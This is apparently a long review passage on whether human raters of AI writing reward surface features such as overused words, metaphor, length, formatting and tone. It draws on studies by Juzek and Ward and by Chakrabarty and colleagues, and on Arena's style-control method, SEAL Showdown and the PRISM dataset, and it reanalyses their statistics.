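#### The second experiment

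*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) changed both the words and the way of getting them into the text. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue thousands of PubMed abstracts. One was the base model, and the other had been trained further, including on preferences. They weighted each word that the trained model used more often according to the size of the increase. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words.

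They then had the trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions of the wrong length and any that contained "delve" or other notorious AI words. For each abstract, they paired the remaining versions with the highest and lowest total weights. They kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences, replacing two whose lengths did not match. No instruction had forced the model to use a word that didn't fit.

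| | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 201 in India | 400, of whom 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia |
| Model that wrote the texts | ChatGPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
| Source of the contrast | Instructions to use or avoid words | Selection from hundreds of versions |
| "Delve" | In the first sentence of half the word-heavy abstracts | Excluded |
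| Ratings analysed | 607 | 4,039 |
| Preference for the word-heavy text | Slightly under half, not significantly different from controls | 52.4% |

The larger sample matters because the expected effect was small. With 607 ratings, an experiment can reliably detect a preference of about 56% to 44%, but would usually miss one of 52% to 48%. Even without its other problems, the first experiment could easily have missed the preference found in the second.

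Several things changed at once, so it isn't possible to say which mattered. The second group of raters might have liked these words more than the first group did, or the new words might have been more appealing. The better way of creating the texts may also have revealed a preference that the forced wording had hidden.

#### How solid the preference is

Juzek and Ward report that the 52.4% result is highly significant, but that significance depends on treating the 4,039 ratings as independent. The ratings aren't independent, because each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. If a few of the 30 word-heavy abstracts happened to be better written, hundreds of ratings would favour them for that reason.

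Their second analysis does allow for differences between people and between pairs, but its very small p-value comes from comparing 52.4% with 0% when it should be compared with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 55.5%. The best estimate is a slight preference, but the experiment doesn't rule out that raters had none.

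Raters chose the word-heavy version 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Because "nuanced" has by far the heaviest weight, the pairs containing it also had the largest differences in weight. Those pairs should have shown the strongest preference for the word-heavy version if raters treated overused words as a simple sign of quality. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out, as "delve" had before, but they noticed the pattern only afterwards and call for more data.

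The two versions of an abstract also differed in more than vocabulary. Llama wrote them separately from the same keywords, so they could have different sentence structures or present the findings in a different order. The versions with the most overused words may have had more of the trained model's other tendencies. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind, but they couldn't rule it out.

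#### Taste or haste

Participants chose the abstract they preferred overall, a question with no right answer, so a real preference for the overused words could be a matter of taste. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may like the way English is changing, since most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots and raters tend to be young. They also consider the shortcut explanation, in which people skim unfamiliar text and look for words that sound scholarly.

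Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of their 400 participants, mainly for failing attention checks, and so removed many of the people most likely to take shortcuts. This makes the data cleaner but less like the work of hurried labellers, unless companies screen their raters just as strictly. Their speed limit was more lenient. By their formula, a rater had to spend only about 15 seconds on a pair of abstracts totalling some 210 words, which is far too little time to read both. Comparing faster and slower raters might have given some evidence of shortcuts, but Juzek and Ward used the times only to exclude people.

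Under the idealised formula, with the penalty weight λ at 0.1, training on even a preference this small would raise the share of word-heavy texts from 50% to 72%.

### The missing experiment on imagery

Critics most often claim that raters reward striking imagery, but this claim is also the least tested. Searches of research preprints found no experiment that added or removed figurative language in a story, kept the rest the same and asked people which version was better.

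The closest experiment is in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026), which used Gemini 3 Pro to write 12 stories of about 400 words each, on three topics and in four tones: clinical, melancholic, witty and surreal. The instructions for the surreal tone asked for "bizarre metaphors" and non-linear time. Each of 115 people on Prolific read one story and rated how creative it was and how much they enjoyed it. They then answered 11 detailed questions and rated its creativity again.

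The surreal and clinical versions of the story about an AI that shuts itself down differ in their events as well as their style. In the surreal version, the decision arrives as "the distinct flavor of rusted iron", an almost pure example of what the critics call an eyeball kick, and the AI eats its own shutdown sequence. In the clinical version, pumps slow down and fans stop. We therefore couldn't tell from a difference in ratings what readers thought of the metaphors.

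Surreal stories scored highest for novelty, at 5.29 out of 7. They scored 4.34 for technical value (style and logic), level with the clinical stories and below the other two tones. They also had less emotional effect than the melancholic stories. Any halo effect from the bizarre metaphors was evidently too weak to raise every rating.

Sathya and colleagues also estimated how much each quality contributed to the overall ratings. Fresh vocabulary accounted for 17.6% of the weight for creativity after the detailed questions, but only 4.5% for enjoyment. Empathy with the characters mattered most for enjoyment. Raters might therefore choose differently depending on whether a developer asks for the more creative story or the one they liked better, even if they aren't using a shortcut.

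The second creativity rating roughly tests whether first impressions last. Clinical stories gained 0.30 points and melancholic ones lost 0.21. Sathya and colleagues attribute these changes to more analytical thinking, but with about 29 readers for each tone, shifts this small could easily be chance. The wording of the second question, whether readers "still" considered the story creative, might also have encouraged them to repeat their first answer. Some readers can't have reflected for long, because the fastest finished the whole survey in 1.7 minutes, about the time it takes to read one story at an ordinary pace.

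*E.A.R.T.H.* (2025), an advertising study, provides a little more evidence. Slogans that the researchers classified as metaphorical scored 4.09 on average, against 3.99 for literal ones. But the researchers sorted existing slogans instead of rewriting them. "The stars light the path ahead for you" and "Green energy makes the future cleaner" advertise different things, so the gap may have nothing to do with metaphor.

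*The human-authorship halo* has better material for testing whether readers like metaphor. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small anecdote in many ways, and its 30 styles included a metaphorical one. Readers chose between a human and an AI version in the same style, so the study did not measure that preference. Asking them to choose between the metaphorical and plain versions would come much closer to measuring it.

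To tell whether raters are using a shortcut or simply like ornate prose, an experiment would also need metaphors that don't make sense. Researchers could give raters three versions of a story, one with plain sentences, one with metaphors that make sense, and one with metaphors that stop making sense when examined closely. Raters who like ornate prose might prefer the second to the first. If they liked the third just as much until someone asked them what its metaphors meant, they would have been responding to the sound of the prose. Researchers could start with Heilig's increasingly nonsensical passages, which OpenAI's models rated highly.

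Developers are already acting on the critics' charge without such a test. *POLARIS* (2026), a project on training small models to write long stories, has a grading guide that penalises "figurative density" even when no single line is bad. One of its tests is whether the constant comparisons make the reader want to skim. The guide exempts rich prose that "earns its texture", but whoever applies the guide has to decide which prose does.

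## Comparisons of trained writers with general readers

Researchers can also test for surface-feature bias by keeping the texts the same and comparing readers with different levels of training. People with graduate training in writing have read many weak metaphors and should be quicker to notice one. If general readers pick an ornate text over a better one because they judge by its surface, trained readers should pick the better one more often.

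### Fifty authors and their imitators

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 trained readers with 516 general readers, who made 10,920 judgements in all. The trained readers came from leading American graduate writing programmes, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop, and also wrote the human texts. Each text was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, among them Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Junot Díaz. The writers received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage, and wrote their own version of that passage. Three writers imitated each author, with no time limit, and were paid $75 per piece.

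OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt. The resulting 150 pairs each contain a human and an AI version of the same passage. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the work of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. A separate copy of the model for each author then learned to turn the summaries back into that author's prose. The researchers left the test passages out of this training. Each copy wrote one excerpt. The researchers regenerated any excerpt that omitted content or copied the author's words, and GPT-4o then corrected grammar and awkward phrasing. Readers compared each excerpt with the three human versions, making 90 pairs.

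Readers did not know who or what had written the excerpts. For quality, they saw two excerpts and chose the better written one. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. Three trained readers judged each pair, and none judged a pair that included their own work. General readers also judged each pair, 19 of them if the AI text came from prompting and 21 if it came from fine-tuning. All readers gave reasons in two or three sentences.

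The general readers were native English speakers with college degrees and perfect approval records on Prolific, where they earned about $15 an hour. Trained readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 each, which is about half an hour's pay for a general reader. The two groups therefore differed in motivation as well as training, and satisficing theory predicts that either difference would lead trained readers to take fewer shortcuts.

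The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Two full-length excerpts take nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so the rule removed people who clicked without reading but not people who skimmed.

### Odds ratios and win rates

The percentages in the table show how often readers chose the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues published the percentages for fine-tuned text, and the percentages for prompted text are calculated from the odds ratios.

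| AI text and question | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. A win rate of 58% means odds of 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, but the published odds ratio is 1.87. Chakrabarty and colleagues define it as the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. When readers must choose one of the two, the odds for the human excerpt are simply the odds for the AI excerpt turned upside down. If p is the share of readers who choose the AI text, then

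odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

With p at 0.58, the formula gives 1.91, which matches 1.87 apart from rounding, and it fits the other three fine-tuned results equally well. We therefore have to take the square root of the odds ratio before converting it to a win rate. An odds ratio of 5.42 means that general readers chose the AI text 70% of the time, whereas the usual definition would give 84%.

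Trained readers preferred the quality of the human writer's work to that of prompted AI text almost three times in four, while general readers leaned towards the AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI on quality and on style, and general readers did so by a wider margin.

The trained readers' preference for fine-tuned text is the least certain of these results. The 95% interval for quality runs from about 52% to 63%. It accounts for each reader voting many times, but not for all 270 of these judgements concerning the same 30 AI excerpts, so it is probably too narrow. Readers also preferred the AI versions on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but this count pools trained and general readers, and general readers cast 21 of every 24 votes.

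### Agreement within each group

Trained readers agreed with each other far more than general readers did. On the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. By a rough calculation, two trained readers chose the same excerpt about 77% of the time (61% expected by chance), and two general readers did so about 55% of the time (51% expected by chance). For fine-tuned text, kappa was 0.67 for trained readers and 0.12 for general readers.

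A kappa of 0.08 doesn't show that general readers chose at random. Kappa measures whether readers agree about particular pairs, and it discounts any preference that applies equally to all pairs. If every general reader had the same slight preference for AI text and otherwise followed personal taste, kappa would be close to zero. But agreement this low is evidence against readers relying on a strong shared cue such as length, as it was for the seven readers who compared 60 pairs of stories.

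Shared taste, as well as closer reading, may explain why the trained readers agreed. They came from a few similar programmes and were judging other writers from those programmes. Like Wells's graders, who agreed most about polish, they could have agreed with each other and still been wrong.

### What trained readers disliked

One pair of excerpts imitates the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. A man named Kant comes out to everyone he knows by email and is disappointed when nobody minds. In the version by GPT-4o with prompting, his subject lines are like "tarot cards predicting his fate", and the following weeks stretch out like "an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three trained readers preferred the human version. One asked why technicolor would "unspool", as it does in the AI text. Another complained that the ending explained what the paragraph had already shown. Critics found the same faults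 in DeepSeek-R1's fiction, but these readers did not know that a model had written the text.

The fine-tuned model's version is crude, funny and full of internet slang, and all three trained readers preferred it to the same human excerpt. One reader praised the human writer's sentences as "clipped and affectless" when comparing the excerpt with the prompted text. A reader comparing it with the fine-tuned text found it "very distant and expository". Both comments are fair, since a restrained passage can look precise beside an overwritten one and flat beside a lively one. The reasons that raters write down may therefore depend on the comparison rather than on fixed standards.

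To measure clichés, one of these faults, the researchers had Claude list possible examples in every excerpt. Two of the researchers then checked the lists separately and kept only the phrases both considered clichés. They also ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

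Trained readers were less likely to choose prompted excerpts with high Pangram scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues examined this effect with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. They found that cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the effect for prompted excerpts and 1.3% after fine-tuning, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

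Pangram's scores add little to this analysis beyond whether a human or an AI wrote each excerpt. The detector scored nearly every human excerpt close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI excerpt close to 1, so a one-unit increase is almost the same as replacing a human text with an AI text. The published coefficient confirms this, since a one-unit increase multiplied the odds that a trained reader would choose an excerpt by exp(−2.01), or 0.13, the same as the odds ratio for AI authorship.

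The 16.4% is therefore roughly the share of the trained readers' dislike of prompted AI text that is associated with clichés. Adding two other measures of style raises the share to 25.4%, leaving about three-quarters unexplained. The trained readers' comments suggest other possible reasons, such as muddled metaphors and endings that spell everything out. General readers did not rate detectable text lower, so the researchers had no such effect to break down for them. The analysis doesn't show whether clichés attracted general readers or merely failed to put them off.

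### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) analyses the written reasons given by the 28 trained readers and 131 general readers. It uses the same 50-author task and three models as the earlier paper, so it adds detail but is not an independent replication.

General readers mainly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said a text was "easier to follow". They also mentioned emotional impact, but not how the text achieved it. Trained readers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and about how these served the passage as a whole.

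This difference could reflect the instructions rather than a tendency among general readers to judge the surface. For the quality question, the instructions listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider. General readers who chose the smoother text were following those instructions, while trained readers who valued an unusual voice were adding a standard of their own. Trained readers also have more vocabulary for explaining their choices. A general reader who found a character convincing might write only that the passage was easy to follow.

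Chakrabarty and colleagues compared readers' quality verdicts with their style verdicts. The correlation between the two fell from 0.64 with prompted text to 0.39 with fine-tuned text for trained readers, but only from 0.52 to 0.45 for general readers. The researchers suggest that general readers may attend to features such as grammar, clarity and flow, but a correlation between two verdicts doesn't show which features produced them.

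Chakrabarty and Dhillon also report different percentages. They say that trained readers preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases with prompted text and AI writing in 62% with fine-tuned text, but the earlier paper's figures work out at about 73% and 58%. The difference could arise if the later paper counts each pair once, according to the majority of its three trained readers. In that case, 82.7% would be 124 of the 150 pairs and 62% would be 56 of the 90. Those majorities are arithmetically possible given the win rates and kappas in the earlier paper.

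### Other tests on general readers

Several studies have tested only general readers. They can't measure the gap between general readers and trained writers, but they show that general readers also like AI text that doesn't imitate famous authors.

In the first experiment of *Bot or not* (2026), by researchers at Villanova University, each participant read one story. Participants rated the AI stories as higher in quality and more absorbing than the human ones. The preprint reports 1,498 participants for this experiment, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports 1,682 for the version in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. Two further experiments had 905 participants, which accounts for press reports of more than 2,500 in total.

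The study used only six stories, three by people and three by AI. The large number of participants makes the average rating of each story precise, but a different choice of three human authors might have reversed the result. One of the researchers, Weisberg, thinks the AI stories did well because they were clearer and more direct. They usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did.

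Processing fluency explains the appeal of a stated theme better than skimming does. A heading is visible at a glance, but someone has to read the story to find a stated theme. A reader could also read every word of a subtle story, miss the theme and honestly conclude that the story had less meaning.

Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry study had a similar result. As *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) summarises it, readers who did not know the source of the poems could not tell AI poems from those of acclaimed poets, and preferred the AI ones. Porter and Machery proposed that the AI poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

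The evidence from Italian is much more limited. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without saying who wrote them. The AI stories did modestly better. With 20 readers, a modest difference could easily be due to chance, and one story can't represent Moravia, let alone human writers. Because two of the three stories were by AI, readers with no preference would name an AI story as their favourite two times in three.

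Public quizzes have attracted far more people. In March 2026 the *New York Times* ran a blind quiz with passages by people and by AI. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a smaller quiz by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence, with 964 voters and eight stories of about 350 words. Its readers also preferred the AI stories and could not reliably tell which stories were written by AI.

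Both quizzes are informal evidence. People chose to take part, some perhaps because they wanted to spot the AI writing, and the results depend on which passages the organisers picked. With 86,000 readers, random error is only a fraction of a percentage point, so the 54% figure is surely accurate for those readers and passages, but it may not hold for others.

### The effect of knowing the author

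Readers also judge a text by who they think wrote it. This bias is separate from a preference for surface features, and the two can affect ratings in opposite directions. In their first experiment, the Villanova researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who wrote it. Participants gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human, but they also gave higher ratings to the stories that AI had written. The highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed a person had written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

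Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, summarises 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants judged the same writing more harshly when they believed AI had produced it. The researchers found this bias very hard to overcome. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* reports that language models acting as judges show the same bias more strongly than people do.

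This bias against AI writing should mostly cancel out in ordinary preference data, because raters know that both responses come from AI. It could still distort comparisons between human and AI writing, even blind ones, if readers guess the source. Trained readers may have marked an excerpt down only because they thought a chatbot wrote it. Software could identify nearly all of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, so trained readers may have identified many of them too.

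*Bot or not* offers some evidence against this. In the two later experiments, people read both a human and an AI story and guessed which was which no better than chance. Self-rated experts in AI guessed better, but self-rated experts in fiction did not. Holloway, in *News Summary*, infers that perceptible differences exist but that people immersed in literature generally can't find them. However, considering yourself an expert in fiction is very different from studying on a graduate writing programme, so the trained readers may have been better at spotting AI than these participants were.

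Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI excerpts. Some were shocked, so they had evidently not recognised the excerpts as AI. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some questioned their own criteria, and some decided that the value of writing lies more in the writer's process and intentions than in the quality of the result.

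These are serious positions about art, but the writers reached them after learning the source, and the excerpts had not changed. The blind choice is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know which text reads better, but it leaves out who wrote the text, which the label experiments indicate readers care about.

### Explaining the gap

The difference between 27% and 57% on prompted text could mean that general readers took shortcuts, that the two groups have different tastes, or that trained readers especially dislike the habits of AI prose.

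When judging whether a passage matches an author's style, general readers seem to miss things that trained readers notice. A difference in taste alone doesn't easily explain the gap, because whether a passage resembles Junot Díaz depends much less on what a reader likes than a choice between lush and plain prose does. With the original on the screen, trained readers chose the human imitation 71% of the time and agreed with each other fairly well (kappa = 0.58). General readers split almost evenly between the human and AI imitations, and agreed with each other little (kappa = 0.10). All three trained readers rejected a Gemini excerpt that turned Díaz's profane mixture of Spanish and English into lines such as "a torrent that mirrored the storm inside you".

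General readers may miss differences that trained readers agree on because they make too little effort or lack practice. The results for fine-tuned text suggest that effort was not the main problem. General readers chose the fine-tuned excerpts as closer in style 80% of the time, and their kappa rose to 0.26. They could not have done this if they had barely looked at the passages. They read closely enough to notice a strong resemblance, but not to detect weaker differences.

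The same results count against the idea that general readers like the typical features of AI prose. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs that Pangram detects, and clichés no longer explained trained readers' choices. If general readers had liked prompted text for its clichés, they should have liked the fine-tuned text less, but their preference for AI rose from 57% to 70%.

Readers compared both prompted and fine-tuned AI text with human writing but never compared the two directly. A Bradley-Terry model can estimate the result of that comparison. Among general readers, the log-odds of AI text winning against human writing were 0.30 for prompted text and 0.85 for fine-tuned text. The difference of 0.55 implies that general readers would choose the fine-tuned text over the prompted text about 63% of the time. For trained readers, the same calculation gives about 79%. Both estimates assume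 that the human excerpts were equally good in both parts of the experiment, although the fine-tuned part covered only 30 of the 50 authors.

By this estimate, trained writers and general readers disagree about how AI compares with human writers but agree about which AI text is better. Preference data usually come from comparisons between two AI texts, so the agreement may matter more to developers than the disagreement. General readers would be noisier judges, so a developer would need more of their votes to reach the same ranking.

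The simplest explanation for general readers' choices is that they value clarity and ease. This fits the reasons they gave, as well as Weisberg's comment about stated themes and Porter and Machery's explanation for the poems. It could also explain part of their enthusiasm for the fine-tuned excerpts, because GPT-4o had smoothed out awkward phrases in a final step. Whether preferring ease is ever a mistake depends on what counts as good writing.

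The evidence best supports the explanation that trained readers dislike AI habits. They named particular clichés and muddled metaphors without knowing the source, and they switched to preferring the AI writing when fine-tuning removed these flaws. But the switch could also have happened because they were marking down texts they suspected came from a chatbot. Researchers could test this by asking trained readers to guess the source after each choice. If readers still rejected an excerpt from a prompted model when they thought a human wrote it, suspicion could not explain those rejections.

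The role of shortcuts is the hardest to determine, because the trained readers had more practice, better pay and a professional interest in the task. Chakrabarty and colleagues' timing records could show whether general readers who took longer made choices closer to those of the trained readers. A better test would be to pay a random half of the general readers the trained readers' rate.

The choice of raters can determine whether AI or human writing wins. If a developer counted only general readers' votes on the quality of the prompted excerpts, the AI would beat the human writers by 57% to 43%. Replacing about a quarter of those readers with trained readers would produce a tie, and replacing more would put the human writers ahead.

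## Statistical studies of large preference datasets

Arena and similar services record hundreds of thousands of votes on answers to people's everyday requests. With that much data, researchers can measure small effects using regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely each of several factors is associated with an outcome when the others are equal. But nobody assigned length or formatting at random, so even if a regression shows that longer answers win more often, researchers can't tell from it whether voters overrate length or longer answers are better.

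### How style control works

Li and colleagues introduced style control in *Does style matter?*, an LMSYS blog post from August 2024. They wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena, and why Claude ranked lower than many people's experience suggested.

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win are the difference between two models' scores. Style control adds a term for each surface feature:

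log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here a and b are the models' scores, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ (gamma) is that feature's weight. The features are the answer's length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages it contains. A computer searches for the scores and weights that together make the recorded votes most probable. If every γ were zero, the ranking would be the same as before.

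The length measure counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

If A has 520 tokens and B has 500, the difference as a share of their combined length is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. If A has 40 and B has 20, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but voters would notice it much more easily between the shorter responses. Li and colleagues apply the same formula to the other three features, then put all four on a common scale so that their weights can be compared.

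The regression can estimate a weight for length because each model's answers vary in length. If a model always wrote long answers and always won, nobody could tell from the votes whether length was the reason. When a model beats the same rivals more often with relatively long answers, the regression gives length a positive weight. It applies this weight to every comparison, so a model that usually writes more than its rivals loses the credit assigned to length.

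### Weights and changes in rank

LMSYS ran the regression three times, holding different features equal.

| Features held equal | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. Assuming the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the models are equally good. This advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, as much as the gap between first and fifteenth place in the November 2026 creative writing ranking. An answer of equal length with one standard deviation more of each of the three kinds of formatting wins only about 52% of the time.

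Adding length to the regression reduced the weight for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, while adding formatting hardly changed the weight for length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so part of the original weight for lists reflected length. The weight for length may likewise reflect something that nobody measured, such as how thorough an answer is.

The changes in rank are now only of historical interest, since newer models have replaced all of these.

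| Model | Ordinary rank | Length held equal | Formatting held equal | All four held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first throughout. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose after controlling for length and fell after controlling for formatting, which suggests that its answers were short and heavily formatted. It finished in its original position. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third.

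The weights have been more stable than the ranks, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) found that they changed fairly little over time. It also found that only about 12% of recent prompts asked for creative writing, compared with 26% for coding. A weight estimated from all the votes is therefore weak evidence of what people reward in a story, where headings are rare and extra length may mean another scene.

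### Tone, emojis and the Llama 4 entry

By early 2025, models on the site had become noticeably more cheerful. In April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji count and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive.

Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, and a neutral tone had a weight of −0.026. The weight for emojis was −0.004, so voters showed no sign of rewarding them when tone and the other features were held equal.

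The effect of tone looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't control for length or model, so some of the advantage may come from better models also writing more positive answers. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

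One of LMArena's own examples shows how tone and quality can get mixed up. A user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot's reply, used to illustrate negative tone, pedantically corrects the question and then answers seven, when the right answer is one. A voter could just as easily have rejected this reply for the wrong answer as for the tone.

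When LMArena controlled for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting, Claude 3.7 rose noticeably, while Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell. The Llama model was already in dispute because Meta had entered it on the leaderboard that month under a name close to that of its new public model, Llama 4 Maverick, although it was a different version tuned for chat. Willison (2025) reproduces LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and changed its rules.

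Meta evidently thought it worthwhile to tune a model for voters. Such tuning can make a model more useful as well as more ingratiating, so it doesn't show that the voters were fooled. The model's drop under sentiment control suggests that some of its success was associated with its tone, but that association may be confounded, as in the riddle about Sally.

The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a public score shortly before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Developers may still test several variants anonymously and release the one they like best. Each variant gets at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 11 points, so the luckiest of ten equally good variants would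 look about 17 points better than it is. Arena guards against this by marking the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes remove the effect of luck, but they would not remove the advantage of a variant that won because voters liked its style, unless style control happened to measure the feature they liked.

### Style control on Arena now

Arena still adds style features to its Bradley-Terry model, and outsiders can do the same with the code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. An entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* implies that Arena normally does this for chat. In August 2025, Arena made the Bradley-Terry model without style features the default for ranking web-search models, because style had different effects there than in chat and Arena wanted to study them first. The value of length therefore depends on the task, and a single weight for it can overcorrect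 for some requests and undercorrect for others.

Arena has since used the same method to correct for two other biases. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Users in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias and began counting these votes in May.

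De Langis and colleagues found no preference for either side among paid raters. Arena's users wanted an answer and were shown two to compare, so they may have had less reason to read both. Correcting for position is also much safer than correcting for length. Being on the left can't make an answer better, so its whole effect is bias and Arena can subtract all of it.

### Waiting time in SEAL Showdown

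The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that Scale AI runs inside its own chat application. The application occasionally shows users a second, anonymous answer beside the one from the model they are using, and users choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad".

Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the two sides are interchangeable, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the decisive votes. These pairs differed greatly in length, since 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, or more than six minutes of reading at 240 words a minute.

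About 89% of the voters had a college degree, and more than half had an advanced or professional one. They had no quota to meet, and around 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer. Arena's results on length therefore don't depend on one site's enthusiasts. But such busy users might well have skimmed, and the report doesn't record how much they read.

Scale's style control differs from Arena's in two ways. It uses the raw difference in token counts, so 500 against 520 counts the same as 20 against 40. It also includes loading time, because both answers appear on the screen as the models write them. Users preferred longer and better formatted answers, as expected, but also slower ones.

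Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder. If so, they are relying on a shortcut that isn't even a property of the text. But on difficult prompts, a long wait could really be a sign of a better answer. Several Claude models took part both with and without lengthy reasoning before answering, and the reasoning versions were slower but did better on those prompts.

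This makes loading time awkward to control for. When Scale held only loading time equal, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second to seventh. Some of that drop may be a penalty for careful reasoning. When Scale held all the style features equal, the Claude model came third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, fell from first to fourth.

The correction is easier to defend for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which often sent text without the codes that produce headings and lists, so users saw it unformatted. Holding formatting equal moved o3 from ninth to fifth by removing a disadvantage that came from how the model was connected to the application. Also holding length and loading time equal returned it to ninth.

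### Ratings in the PRISM dataset

Votes record which answer people chose but seldom what they wanted from an answer. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, has both. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen et al., October 2026) uses PRISM to compare what people say they value with what they reward.

The 1,396 participants were crowdworkers living in 35 countries. They first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities were to them. Chen and colleagues used seven of these qualities: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and a match with the participant's own values. Participants then held a median of six conversations each. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 usable ratings.

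Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer by computer. Seven were meant to capture the qualities in the survey. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. The other five were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI". They compared answers only within a conversation, which holds the person and the prompt constant, and controlled for the model and the answer's position on the screen.

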